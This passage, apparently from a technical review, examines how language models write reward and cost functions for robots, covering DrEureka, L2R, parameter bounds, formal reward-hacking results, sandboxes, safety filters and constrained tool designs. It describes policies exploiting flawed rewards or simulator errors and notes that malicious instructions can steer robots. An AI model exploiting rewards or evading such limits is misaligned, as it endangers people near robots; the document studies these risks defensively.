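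The first two rows differ only in the safety instruction. The robot trained with the reward written without it fell on its face at the starting line, although it had been the faster of the two in simulation, at 1.83 meters per second. DrEureka's best result on the real robot was coincidentally the same speed.

The robot fell because the fitness function did not penalize its dragging gait and the gait worked in the simulator. A better fitness function could have rejected the gait before the robot was tested on the track. The comparison involves only one final reward of each kind, so it doesn't show how often plain Eureka rewards would fail on hardware.

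Adding domain randomization raised the average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 meters per second. This average is fairer to compare with the human design than the best result, because the researchers identified the best of the 16 by running all of them on the robot. By average speed, DrEureka was 26% faster than the human design. However, the policy from the human design was trained to run at a range of speeds, while DrEureka trained only for the speed in the test.

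### Errors the reward can absorb

Engineers sometimes know about a simulator's errors in advance and can warn the language model. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the simulator occasionally reported false, extreme rotation speeds. A reward proportional to speed would have encouraged the hand to trigger these readings, so Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to aim for about 0.25 radians per second, while allowing faster rotation.

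GPT-4 wrote a reward that rises in proportion to speed up to 0.25 and then levels off:

0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − ω)

where ω is the cube's rotation speed. However large a false reading is, this term cannot exceed 1.25. A reward equal to the speed would give 100 for a reading of 100.

On the real hand, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 radians for the human design, and neither dropped it. The DrEureka policies averaged 4.67 radians, but they held the cube for an average of only 16.3 seconds because some of them dropped it.

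A policy can work on a real robot despite a known error in the simulator. The simulator for the balancing task treated the yoga ball as rigid, but the real one was soft and bouncy. The prompt GPT-4 used to choose the physics ranges included this information. The robot stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation with random disturbances. A person held a horizontal strap to keep the robot from falling.

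### The same reward with different physics

To choose physics ranges, DrEureka first tests the policy trained on the generated reward. It changes one physical property at a time and records the values at which the robot still succeeds. GPT-4 then chooses a range for each property within those limits.

For the robot dog, the test cut the maximum shift in center of mass from 10 meters to 0.1 meters. It also cut the maximum change in gravity from 10 meters per second squared, enough to cancel gravity, to 1 meter per second squared. In one example, GPT-4 chose still smaller limits of 0.05 meters and 0.2 meters per second squared.

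Ma and colleagues also tried the method without the narrowed limits. GPT-4 received only the names of the physical properties in one version and the wide initial ranges in another. In each version, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the safety system that cuts power to the motors. The researchers recorded the speed of these runs as zero, which brought the average speeds down to 0.09 and 0.08 meters per second.

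GPT-4's choices within the narrowed limits also mattered. Ranges picked at random inside those limits produced an average of 0.98 meters per second, worse than no randomization. Using the full limits as the training ranges produced 1.43 meters per second, and the robot exerted more torque at its hips than under GPT-4's ranges. Too much variation can result in a policy trained to handle conditions it will never meet.

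All of these policies trained on the same reward function, including its terms for smooth actions and joint limits, so no one could have told the safe policies from the dangerous ones by reading the reward code alone. The simulated scores were not much help either, because each policy trained under different physics, which meant its score was not directly comparable with the others. Ma and colleagues had no way to choose among the policies in advance, so they ran every one on the robot and relied on its motor protection to stop the worst ones.

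## What can go wrong inside a template with bounded parameters?

A template prevents some of the failures that generated code can cause. L2R's template has no bonus for each forward step, so GPT-4 could not use it to write the reward that sent a grid-world agent walking in circles. Engineers wrote the formula for each term, so the model cannot get one wrong. But the model still chooses the numbers, and a robot can do harm even when every number looks reasonable.

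### How tight are the published limits?

Parameter bounds are limits that software enforces on the numbers a language model may enter. A range that appears only in the prompt is just an instruction, which the model may not follow. The L2R prompts state a range for a few quantities and none for the rest:

| Quantity | Range in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Timing of one foot's step relative to the others | 0 to 1 |
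| Share of each step that a foot spends in the air | 0 to 1 |
| Heading | 0 to 2π |
| Opening of a drawer or faucet | 0 to 1 |
| Torso height, pitch and roll | none |
| Forward, sideways and turning speed | none |
| Foot height, stepping frequency and size of swing | none |
| Height and rotation of an object | none |
| Duration of the movement | none |

The stated ranges define what the numbers mean but do little to keep the robot safe. For example, a step timing of 1.2 means the same as 0.2, so exceeding this range would probably do no harm. Forward speed has no stated range, though a value of 10 meters per second could do harm.

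Yu and colleagues describe no software that rejects or adjusts an extreme number. They also rely on an instruction in the prompt to stop the model from inventing functions. Python stops with an error when code calls a function that doesn't exist, but it will run code that defines a new one. The prompt for their code-as-policy baseline contains the same ban, yet one of GPT-4's printed answers defines two new functions. The example is harmless, because the functions only combine permitted commands and another rule in that prompt seems to allow helper functions, but it shows that such a ban can be interpreted in more than one way.

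Yu and colleagues credit the template with making L2R more stable, but they do not present it as a safety measure. They measure stability by how consistently the model's answers lead to a completed task.

Other templates have enforced bounds, such as the fixed ranges for Gan and colleagues' search-and-rescue robot. Even these limits may not prevent a dangerous plan.

### Why limits on each weight don't limit the path

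Suppose a delivery robot has to go down a hallway where someone is standing. Its template has one cost for time and another for entering a person's space:

C = w_time · t + w_clear · p

Here t is the travel time in seconds, and p is a penalty that is zero if the robot keeps its distance. The robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | Time | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the person's space | 4 s | 0.2 | 4 · w_time + 0.2 · w_clear |
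| Detour around the person | 5 s | 0 | 5 · w_time |

The straight route costs less when 0.2 · w_clear is less than w_time, or in other words when w_clear is below 5 · w_time.

Now suppose software limits w_time to between 0.5 and 2, and w_clear to between 1 and 10. The robot can still cut through the person's space, although these limits look cautious because they let the weight on clearance go much higher than the weight on time. It cuts through at any w_clear below 10 when w_time is 2, and at any w_clear below 2.5 even when w_time is at its minimum of 0.5. If every allowed combination were equally likely, it would cut through 58% of the time.

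A small change in a weight can switch the robot's route. With w_time at 1 and w_clear at 5.1, the straight route costs 5.02 and the detour costs 5, so the robot takes the detour. With w_clear at 4.9, the straight route costs 4.98, so the robot goes straight. The weight fell by 4% and the lowest cost by only 0.02, so the switch is hard to notice from the cost alone. This matters for controllers like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on legged robots, which lets a user change the relative weights while the robot is moving.

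Separate limits on the weights fail here because the choice of route depends on the ratio between them. Doubling both weights doubles the penalty for each route and leaves the choice unchanged. The limits in this example let w_clear range from half of w_time to 20 times w_time.

Engineers could require the safety weight, w_clear, to be above 10, which is five times the highest w_time. They could also limit the two weights jointly, for example by having software require w_clear to be at least 6 · w_time. The joint limit leaves the language model more freedom, because a w_time of 0.5 then needs a w_clear of only 3.

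But both solutions are designed for this hallway. In general, the robot cuts through when

w_clear / w_time < time saved / penalty

If the detour took 8 seconds instead of 5, the straight route would save 4 seconds, and w_clear would have to be more than 20 times w_time to keep the robot from taking it. No fixed ratio works for every building, which is a reason to make minimum distance a hard constraint instead of a penalty.

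### Targets can act like weights

This problem can also occur in L2R, even though its functions do not let the language model set weights. L2R squares its errors, so a distant target has more influence than a near one.

Take the robot dog, with its default weights of 1.0 for torso height and 0.1 for forward speed. Sinking 20 centimeters below the target height costs 1.0 × 0.2², or 0.04. The benefit of speeding up from 0 to 1 meter per second depends on the target speed:

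- With a target of 1 meter per second, the speed cost falls from 0.1 to 0. The robot gains 0.1, which is 2.5 times the cost of sinking.
- With a target of 10 meters per second, the speed cost falls from 10 to 8.1. The robot gains 1.9, which is about 48 times the cost of sinking.

With the higher target, the first meter per second of speed adds 19 times as much reward, although the weight is still 0.1. If the robot could gain speed by dropping its torso, the height term would do little to stop it. A template with fixed weights therefore needs enforced bounds on its targets.

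### How well do language models choose weights?

*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a language model to set reward weights during reinforcement learning (RL). The paper's system, AHRS, divides a reward into components, which for a drone include getting close to a target, staying upright and not spinning. The weights determine how strongly each component influences the policy's next update.

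Before training, GPT-4o writes a set of formulas for calculating the weights of the reward components. One formula gives more weight to components that are already earning high rewards, and another to those that are improving quickly. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o receives the robot's results on each component and picks a formula, which software uses to calculate the weights.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-4o set the weights directly and a version in which software picked formulas at random. The scores are the total reward collected on six simulated tasks:

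| Task | Ordinary RL | Weights set directly by GPT-4o | Random formula | Formula chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | 22.3 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 9,503 | 9,281 | 9,302 | 10,118 |
| Shadow robot hand | 7,000 | 7,100 | 6,817 | 7,642 |
| Drone | 1,268 | 1,220 | 1,300 | 1,344 |
| Allegro robot hand | 4,502 | 3,847 | 4,018 | 4,647 |
| Two-legged Cassie | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.67 |

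Weights that GPT-4o set directly did worse than weights calculated with formulas it chose on all six tasks, by 3% to 17%. They also did worse than ordinary RL on three tasks and beat randomly chosen formulas on only three. GPT-4o seems to have been better at choosing formulas than at choosing the weights directly.

A base weight may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues describe adding 0.5 to every calculated weight in the main system, which keeps a component from dropping out when its calculated weight is close to zero. They don't mention doing this when GPT-4o set the weights directly.

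A template can also limit the ratio between weights. One of the formulas produces positive weights that add up to 1. The software then adds 0.5 to each, which puts every weight between 0.5 and 1.5, so no component can count more than three times as much as another. This may keep training steady, but it would be the wrong limit for the hallway robot, whose clearance weight has to be more than five times its time weight. Engineers have to know which term protects people before they can choose a useful limit on the ratio.

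The experiment measured only task reward, so it doesn't show whether the chosen formulas made the robots safer. It does suggest that a template alone doesn't make a language model good at choosing weights.

### What the template leaves out

No choice of parameters can protect something the template doesn't measure. Without a clearance term, the hallway robot would take the straight route every time. None of the terms Yu and colleagues list for their simulated robots refers to a person, an obstacle or contact force.

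Suppose a user tells the robot arm to put the apple in the bowl but stay away from the user's hand. GPT-4 can only name objects on a fixed list, such as the apple, the bowl and the drawer handle. The prompt forbids it to add objects or extra details, and the template has no line for reporting a part of the request that doesn't fit. GPT-4 would probably fill in the lines about the apple and the bowl and leave out the hand. Under another rule in the prompt, the code doesn't need to add actions missing from the plan, "such as stopping the robot".

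The language model can sometimes work around a term missing from the template. If a user asks the robot dog to be careful around a child, GPT-4 could choose a low speed or a destination farther from the child. But this only helps if GPT-4 makes such a choice and the child stays in the expected place.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a cleaning robot to show when an omission from the reward matters. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. If the reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the robot may skip the kitchen, but the reward never favors a plan the owner would consider worse. If the reward counts only the attic, it favors cleaning the attic alone, which scores 1, over cleaning the other two rooms, which scores 0, even though the owner would value these plans at 1 and 2.

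Their rule of thumb for this example is that the omitted details together should not matter more than any single detail in the reward. A person's safety matters more than saving a second, so a template that measures time but not clearance breaks this rule.

### When is a reward impossible to hack?

Skalse and colleagues also prove a general result. Let J₁(π) be the total that a policy π can expect to collect under the written reward, and J₂(π) the total under the reward that the designer really wants. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

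J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The theorem applies when the robot can choose from a continuous range of policies, including every small adjustment to at least one of them. In that case, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same total. Such a constant total makes a reward useless because it gives the robot no reason to prefer any behavior.

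The hallway shows why this condition is so strict. Suppose the designer thinks w_clear should be 10 times w_time, but the template uses 8. With w_time at 1, consider a change of path that saves 0.9 seconds and adds 0.1 to the penalty:

- Under the template, the cost changes by −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, so the new path looks better.
- Under the designer's weights, the cost changes by −0.9 + 1.0 = +0.1, so the new path is worse.

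If the robot can trade time against clearance across a continuous range of policies, a pair like this exists no matter how close the template's ratio is to 10. The proof extends this idea to every state and action by writing total reward as a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state.

Parameter bounds cannot make a template unhackable, because they restrict the rewards but not the policies. Every useful setting within the bounds remains hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would. The same is true of free-form code, but code could in principle express the designer's exact ranking, while a template cannot do so at any setting if it lacks a necessary term.

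Skalse and colleagues also prove that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best possible. If the list of policies is finite, however, some useful rewards are unhackable even though they don't rank every policy as the designer would. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem for finite lists, which needs an extra condition to exclude some very simple sets of policies.

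A robot that chooses among ten fixed walking styles would have a finite set of policies, but L2R's planner can adjust every joint. Even with ten styles, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, not that the engineers have written it. A speed limit would remove the fastest policies but leave a continuous range of slower ones, so the reward would still be hackable in the formal sense, although the worst outcomes might be less harmful.

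These results are a weak guide to how often robots will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues emphasize that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking, and they concede that their definition may be too strict. A single tiny disagreement between two rewards satisfies it, even if the optimizer would never find the policies involved. Their proofs also assume finite numbers of states and actions, but a robot's joints move continuously.

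The definition is much less demanding when someone compares only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two policies, the best one under a learned reward and a reference policy. This tests only whether the learned reward misjudges the comparison between those two.

### Movements that work only in simulation

Even a perfect reward can produce bad behavior if the simulator is wrong. The template described the goal correctly when Yu and colleagues prepared L2R for a real arm, but they found that MuJoCo MPC could solve tasks in simulation with fast, dexterous movements beyond the abilities of current hardware.

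In the DrEureka experiments, robots trained on the same reward moved safely or dangerously depending on the simulated physics, which shows that RL has this problem too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes the problem by replacing the two rewards in Skalse and colleagues' definition with two models of how the world responds to actions, such as a simulator and reality. The pair is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality.

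With a continuous range of policies, any two models that both distinguish between policies are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the same order. For finite lists of policies, the paper shows by counterexample that the conditions guaranteeing an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model.

Planning less far ahead can limit the damage. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the paper calculates a safe horizon:

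H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here ε is the largest disagreement the designer will tolerate, and δ is the largest difference between the two models' predicted probabilities for the next state, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. H is an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.01 and the designer tolerates a disagreement worth one step's maximum reward, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends H to 101 steps.

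This formula is hard to apply to MuJoCo, which predicts a single next state. If that state differs even slightly from the real one, δ can equal 1, and H falls to 2 steps. The result supports the idea that errors build up over a long plan, but engineers can't use it to determine how far ahead a robot arm can safely plan.

Yu and colleagues dealt with the fast movements by adding a fixed term to the reward. Its residual has these parts:

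- 3 times the gripper's velocity, if its speed is above 0.3
- the joints' velocity, if their speed is above 0.7
- 0.05 times the object's velocity
- 0.1 times the difference between the gripper's and the object's velocities, when the two are within 0.1 of each other
- 0.4 times the gripper's distance from fully open when it is away from an object, or from fully closed when it is near one

The paper doesn't give units, but the gripper's speed limit is presumably 0.3 meters per second. The gripper-speed term, squared like L2R's other residuals, is zero at that speed and 3.24 at 0.6 meters per second. Because the term is a penalty and not a hard constraint, the planner can still choose a fast movement if it improves the other terms enough.

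For example, suppose the arm has to lift an object at a steady speed, and the object's height has the default weight of 10 from the simulated arm. The table adds up the costs over the whole lift, assuming a weight of 1 for the speed penalty and ignoring the smaller parts of the term:

| Height of the lift | Total cost at 0.3 m/s | Total cost at 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.39 | 0.69 for height + 2.70 for speed = 3.39 |
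| 1.0 m | 11.11 | 5.56 for height + 5.40 for speed = 10.96 |
| 1.5 m | 37.50 | 18.75 for height + 8.10 for speed = 26.85 |

The slow movement scores better for a half-meter lift, but the fast one scores better at 1.5 meters and slightly better at 1 meter, the height target in the prompt's sample code. At those two heights, a planner that looks far enough ahead would exceed the speed threshold, even though the engineers' penalty is working as written.

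## What can be checked or blocked before the robot moves?

A filled-in template is a short list of numbers, including the torso height GPT-4 set for the standing robot dog. Software can compare each number with a limit and reject the answer before the planner receives it. This check is fast and gives the same result every time, but passing it doesn't prove that the plan is safe, as the hallway example showed.

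Reward code is harder to review than a fixed template because reading it is not a reliable check. Someone also has to run it and see what a robot learns from it. A reviewer who only reads the code might trust Eureka's "angular velocity penalty", which barely penalized fast spinning, or reject a counterintuitive reward that trains a robot better than the human-written reward does.

### What a sandbox stops

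In their grid-world experiments, Wang and colleagues ran each generated reward in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, with access to only a few harmless functions such as basic math, minimum and maximum. They also tested each program on made-up inputs. If a program failed, the language model had up to three more attempts. Cardenoso and Caarls run similar tests in LEARN-Opt to check that a program runs and that its output has the right type and shape.

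Without a sandbox, a faulty or malicious reward program could delete files or send data over the internet. Software can also scan the code for forbidden commands without running it. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 29 such checks for control programs that language models write. Six are security checks, covering things such as imported libraries, file access and commands that run text as code. Others look for outputs outside a fixed range or divisions that could fail.

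One security check looks for attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, because Python code can use them to reach functions that a simple sandbox has removed. In the system's best run, one check correctly flagged a program that kept data in a global variable, but another repeatedly gave false warnings because it did not recognize names defined inside nested functions.

None of these checks would reject the reward that led an agent to walk in circles, because a bonus for each forward step is harmless arithmetic. The reward code had passed Wang and colleagues' validation, and only training an agent revealed the problem.

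If a reviewer can guess the bad behavior, software could check the reward for it without training an agent. It could apply the reward to a recording of an agent that circles and a recording of one that reaches the goal. Circling would earn more, which would reveal the flaw. This test would miss any behavior that nobody thought to record.

Engineers don't need a sandbox for a template if the language model returns only numbers. In L2R the model returns code, so engineers need to take the same precautions when running it as they would with free-form rewards.

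### How much time is there to check?

With reinforcement learning (RL), engineers can test the trained policy thousands of times in simulation, then on a real robot with a safety strap, and deploy it only after it passes. These tests still depend on the simulator and on what the engineers measure, as the robot dogs in DrEureka showed.

With model-predictive control (MPC), a new cost function takes effect almost at once. This speed let Yu and colleagues correct L2R in conversation, but when a robot arm is next to a person, a bad cost function could injure them before anyone notices the problem. Engineers could simulate the new cost function for a few seconds first, but the planner may behave differently in a situation they did not simulate.

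Free-form code is hardest to review when it is combined with MPC. In CoRAL, the language model can revise the cost function about once a second, and nobody can read a program that quickly. The system must either wait for approval of each revision or rely on something other than the cost function to keep the robot safe.

### Asking the user first

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, make the system wait. GPT-4o-mini sets a target speed for a simulated car and adjusts its cost function by rating six terms from 1 to 10: lane position, speed, steering angle, steering rate, acceleration and collision risk. The printed prompt also allows 0, which would switch a term off. As in *Hey Robot!*, software divides each rating by the average rating, then multiplies the result by a value that experts chose for that term.

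Before the new weights take effect, the language model describes the change in everyday language, and the passenger accepts it or objects. The passenger never sees the numbers. In one exchange, the passenger asked the car to be "super fast", and the description mentioned quick acceleration and sharper turns. The passenger replied that there was a lot of traffic. The revised proposal raised the rating for collision risk from 5 to 7 and lowered the target speed from 15 to 12 meters per second.

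Confirmation can catch a misunderstood request, but it is less likely to catch bad numbers, because the model that chose the numbers also writes the description and no software checks that the two agree. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge doubts about how faithful language models' explanations are. As a partial remedy, they let the passenger make further corrections while the car is driving.

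A description can also be accurate but leave out something important. The model rated collision risk 5 both for a passenger who felt dizzy and for one who was very late. For the dizzy passenger, it also gave high ratings to gentle acceleration and steering. These raised the average, so the final weight on collision risk was 86, compared with 115 for the late passenger. Compared with the late passenger's weights, collision risk counted for more relative to speed but much less relative to gentle braking. The description mentioned gentler turns and less sudden braking, but not this trade-off.

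One experiment ended in a simulated crash. The researchers' scene description told the model that the car had safely joined a lane and faced no immediate collision risk. The car had not yet merged, and it hit a vehicle that did not make room. Calculated from the printed ratings, the collision weight was 100, the same as the experts' setting, but the speed weight was 40% above their setting and the acceleration weight was 40% below it. A minimum for the collision weight would not have blocked these settings unless it was higher than the experts' setting.

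The cost function also included a very large penalty for plans with a collision probability above about 5%, and the language model could not change this penalty. The car crashed anyway, possibly because a penalty only ranks the available plans. If a car is already going too fast for any of them to be safe, the planner still carries one out.

These experiments used eight fixed requests, and traffic kept the car's average speed between 3.14 and 3.54 meters per second for all of them. The experiments show that the ratings respond sensibly to requests and corrections, but they don't show how often real passengers would notice a harmful change.

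### Limits outside the reward

A hard constraint rules out unsafe plans instead of only penalizing them. A safety filter between the controller and the motors can enforce such a constraint. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes filters that change each command only as much as needed to keep the robot in a safe region.

For example, let h be a robot's distance from a person minus the 0.5 meters it must always keep. A simple filter enforces the rule

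dh/dt ≥ −h

This means h may not shrink by more than its own value per second. The robot may approach a stationary person at up to 1 meter per second when it has 1 meter to spare, but at only 0.1 meters per second when it has 10 centimeters to spare. The filter would keep the hallway robot out of the person's space whatever weights the language model chose.

Researchers have also used filters during RL training to limit which policies the robot explores, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes.

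A filter can also prevent the robot from doing its job. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

### Computing where the robot can still stay safe

In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) build safety constraints into the planner. A language model turns a request into a cost function, and engineers define the constraints separately.

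The engineers first choose a margin l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which must never fall below zero. Here x is the robot's state. A method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis then calculates the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from that state onward:

V(x) = max over possible actions of [min over future time of l]

The safe set contains every state for which V(x) is zero or more.

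Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 10 meters per second and can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. At 12 meters from the wall, V is 2, so the car is in the safe set. At 8 meters, V is −2, so the car will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can.

A planner with a horizon of 0.2 seconds simulates only about 2 meters of driving at this speed. Even with a constraint against hitting the wall, the wall would appear in its simulation too late for the car to avoid it. Wang, Jordana and colleagues therefore designed their planner with a second constraint, that every plan must end in the safe set. The planner searches for the lowest cost only among plans that meet both constraints. If a language model wrote a cost that rewarded hitting the wall, the car would drive toward the wall but stop before reaching it.

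The paper proves that a robot that starts in the safe set will always have another allowed plan, because each plan ends in a state from which the robot can remain safe. The proof doesn't depend on the cost, so it holds even if the language model makes a mistake or someone has manipulated it.

But the proof assumes that the planner's model of the robot is exact and that nothing disturbs the motion. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 meters per second squared, it needs almost 17 meters to stop and will hit the wall 12 meters away. The robot also has to know where the obstacles are, and the planner has to find an allowed plan in time. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need for accurate models and heavy computation as practical problems for safety filters that rely on a model of the robot.

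Wang, Jordana and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Both planners in the comparison had the obstacle constraint, but only one had to end its plans in the safe set:

| Planning horizon | Success with the safe set | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.1 s) | 100% | 80% |
| 20 steps (0.2 s) | 100% | 90% |
| 40 steps (0.4 s) | 99% | 98% |

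The safe set helped most when the planner could not plan far ahead. It also made the car slightly more cautious. When the planner looked 20 steps ahead, the car's route had a lower cost than the other planner's in 46% of trials.

In the second test, a simulated arm with limited joint acceleration had to move a cup of coffee past an obstacle. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with the safe set and 3 of 15 without it. The researchers had calculated the car's safe set on a grid of 3.75 million states. The arm's state has 12 dimensions, and a grid with 50 values for each would have more than 10²⁰ points, so they trained a neural network to approximate V instead. They acknowledge that this removes the formal guarantee.

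The cost function in both tests was the distance to the goal, and no language model wrote it. So only the proof supports the claim that the limits hold despite a language model's errors, and the arm did not meet the proof's conditions.

### Bounds around a path

*Language-guided Manipulator Motion Planning with Bounded Task Space* (Oelerich, Hartl-Nesic and Kugi, 2025) limits where a robot arm can move instead of calculating every safe state. A language model, working with a vision model, writes Python code that calls a path planner. The planner produces a path of straight segments and bounds on how far the robot may stray from it. A model predictive controller called BoundMPC then finds a smooth movement within those bounds.

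*BoundMPC* separates progress along the path from sideways deviation, and the bounds on deviation can differ by direction. For example, a robot hand passing a shelf on its left might be allowed to stray 4 centimeters to the left but 20 centimeters to the right. The controller could then cut a corner on the right without coming near the shelf.

Oelerich and colleagues demonstrated the system on everyday manipulation tasks, in simulation and on a real arm. Their summary of the results includes no success rates, so the demonstrations are better evidence that the approach can work than that it works reliably.

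The bounds also depend more on the language model than the safe set in the previous example does, because generated code requests the path. If the code names the wrong cup, the arm can pick it up while staying within every bound. *Incremental Language Understanding for Online Motion Planning of Robot Manipulators* (Abrams, Oelerich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes spoken instructions to a bounded planner as constraints while the arm is moving, so a misunderstood word could change a limit as well as a goal.

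### Refusing unfamiliar instructions

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checks the language model's plan before turning it into a cost. The model divides a command such as "stack all cubes" into subtasks like moving the gripper 0.05 meters to the right of an object. Separate software converts each subtask into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then maps the embedding to weights on a fixed set of cost terms.

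The network learned this mapping from 90 example subtasks with 20 demonstrations each. A subtask unlike the examples could produce unsuitable weights, so the software first calculates how much of each example's embedding it would have to add or subtract to approximate the new subtask's embedding. It combines these amounts into one number and rejects the subtask if that number exceeds 3.0.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the examples have embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A new subtask at (1, 0.05) is half the first plus half the second, which gives a score of 0.71. A subtask at (1, 1) is −9 times the first plus 10 times the second, which gives a score of 13.5, so it fails. The score ignores any part of the new embedding that the examples cannot reproduce. In principle, a subtask with nothing in common with the examples would therefore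 score zero and pass, though real sentences rarely have embeddings that unrelated.

After a rejection, the language model plans again. In the experiments, the system would refuse the task if the model had no valid plan after five attempts. Rickenbach and colleagues ran each of four simulated tasks 50 times:

| Task | Success | Failure from wrong subtasks | Failure from a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
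| Stack four cubes | 88% | 6% | 0% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 60% | 30% | 8% |
| Build a pyramid | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Wipe a pan | 94% | 2% | 4% |

The remaining failures came from imprecise costs or constraints. In the earlier system NARRATE, a language model writes the costs and constraints itself. NARRATE's success rates on the four tasks were 92%, 58%, 76% and 62%, so the fixed cost terms did about as well on three tasks and much better on wiping the pan.

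The check can miss a plan that is wrong as a whole, because each step can still resemble a demonstrated step. It never rejected a plan for the L task, yet 30% of the runs failed because the subtasks did not add up to what the user had asked for.

The check worked better on a command outside the range of the robot's examples, which included movements of 4 to 12 centimeters. When told to open a drawer by 5 or 10 centimeters, the robot opened it by 5.8 and 8.9 centimeters, respectively. When told to open it by 15 centimeters, it refused. Refusing is useful if the robot would otherwise move unpredictably, but it also limits what the robot can do.

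### Checking the whole motion

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, August 2026) restricts the language model further by giving it no control over costs. The system gives Claude Sonnet 4 a small set of typed tools, which are commands with a fixed format for each input. A pouring command names a target container, a tilt angle and a duration. The model cannot specify a position or a path.

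The software makes three checks on each command:

- **Format:** all the required inputs are present and have the right type.
- **Range:** values such as the tilt are within fixed limits.
- **Reference:** the named object exists in the scene that the camera has detected.

If the command passes, a motion planner works out the full movement from a template that engineers wrote. The software replays the movement in a 3D model of the scene, and the arm moves only if the replay shows no collision or impossible position. When a request is ambiguous, such as "pour into the cup" when there are two cups, the language model can ask the user a question but cannot move the arm.

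Hong and colleagues ran four pouring tasks ten times each on a real robot arm. The full system succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for a scripted sequence. The script did slightly better on the easiest task (90% against 80%) but much worse on the hardest (10% against 60%).

A third version had all the same checks but let the language model choose the order of steps, and it succeeded in only 47.5% of attempts. Turning off automatic retries lowered the full system's success rate to 25.0%. The checks alone therefore did not make the system reliable. The experiments also don't show how many accidents the checks prevented, because every version tested kept them.

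In a separate task, the arm put fruit in a bowl in 9 of 10 attempts. In the other attempt, it collided with something because the camera had misjudged an object's position. The movement had passed the collision check, which used the misjudged position.

### Which harms are left to the reward?

When a constraint covers a harm and its assumptions hold, the form of the reward matters much less for that harm. A car with a correct safe set will not hit the wall, whether its cost function came from a template or free-form code. Free-form code is therefore easier to justify when engineers can express the main danger as a distance or a speed and the robot can measure it reliably. Limits that the language model cannot edit also help against malicious instructions. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, reports that such instructions can make robots behave harmfully.

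The reward still determines what the robot does within the limits. A robot can satisfy every collision constraint while holding a cup out of a patient's reach. The form of the reward also affects how often the limits restrict the robot's actions, and a robot that keeps hitting them may never finish its task.

Engineers have to write the constraints in advance, so the list can have gaps, just as a template can. In the coffee test, the obstacle constraint applied only to the end of the arm, so the elbow could have hit the obstacle without violating the constraint. The pouring system does not model liquids, so a movement could pass its collision check and still overfill a cup with hot coffee.

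None of the constraints in these experiments limits how hard a robot presses on a person. The care robot that scratches an itch can't be made safe by keeping it at a distance, because it has to touch the patient. Engineers could add a force limit if the robot had the right sensors. Constraints are harder to write for harms that depend on what an object is or who is nearby, such as handing a patient the wrong pills or leaving a knife where a child can reach it. The robot could do either while moving slowly and gently, without touching anything it shouldn't.

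## Can a design combine the flexibility of code with the limits of a template?

Hard constraints do not prevent many harms, which the reward must then discourage, so it matters which parts of the reward a language model may write. Several later systems divide the work differently from L2R and Eureka. Some let the model propose new terms but not choose the numbers in them, and others accept only code that fits a prescribed form.

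### Formulas from the model, numbers from experts

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating how measured quantities should behave over time. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, had GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 use it to write requirements for a simulated four-legged robot. One example concerns z, the height of the robot's center of mass:

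G(z ≥ z_min)

G means "always", here during the current step and the H steps before it. Each formula has a robustness, which measures how far the robot is from breaking the requirement:

ρ = the lowest value of z − z_min during those steps

If z_min is 0.20 meters and the robot dips to 0.18 meters, ρ is −0.02. If its lowest point is 0.23 meters, ρ is 0.03. Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses these values as rewards.

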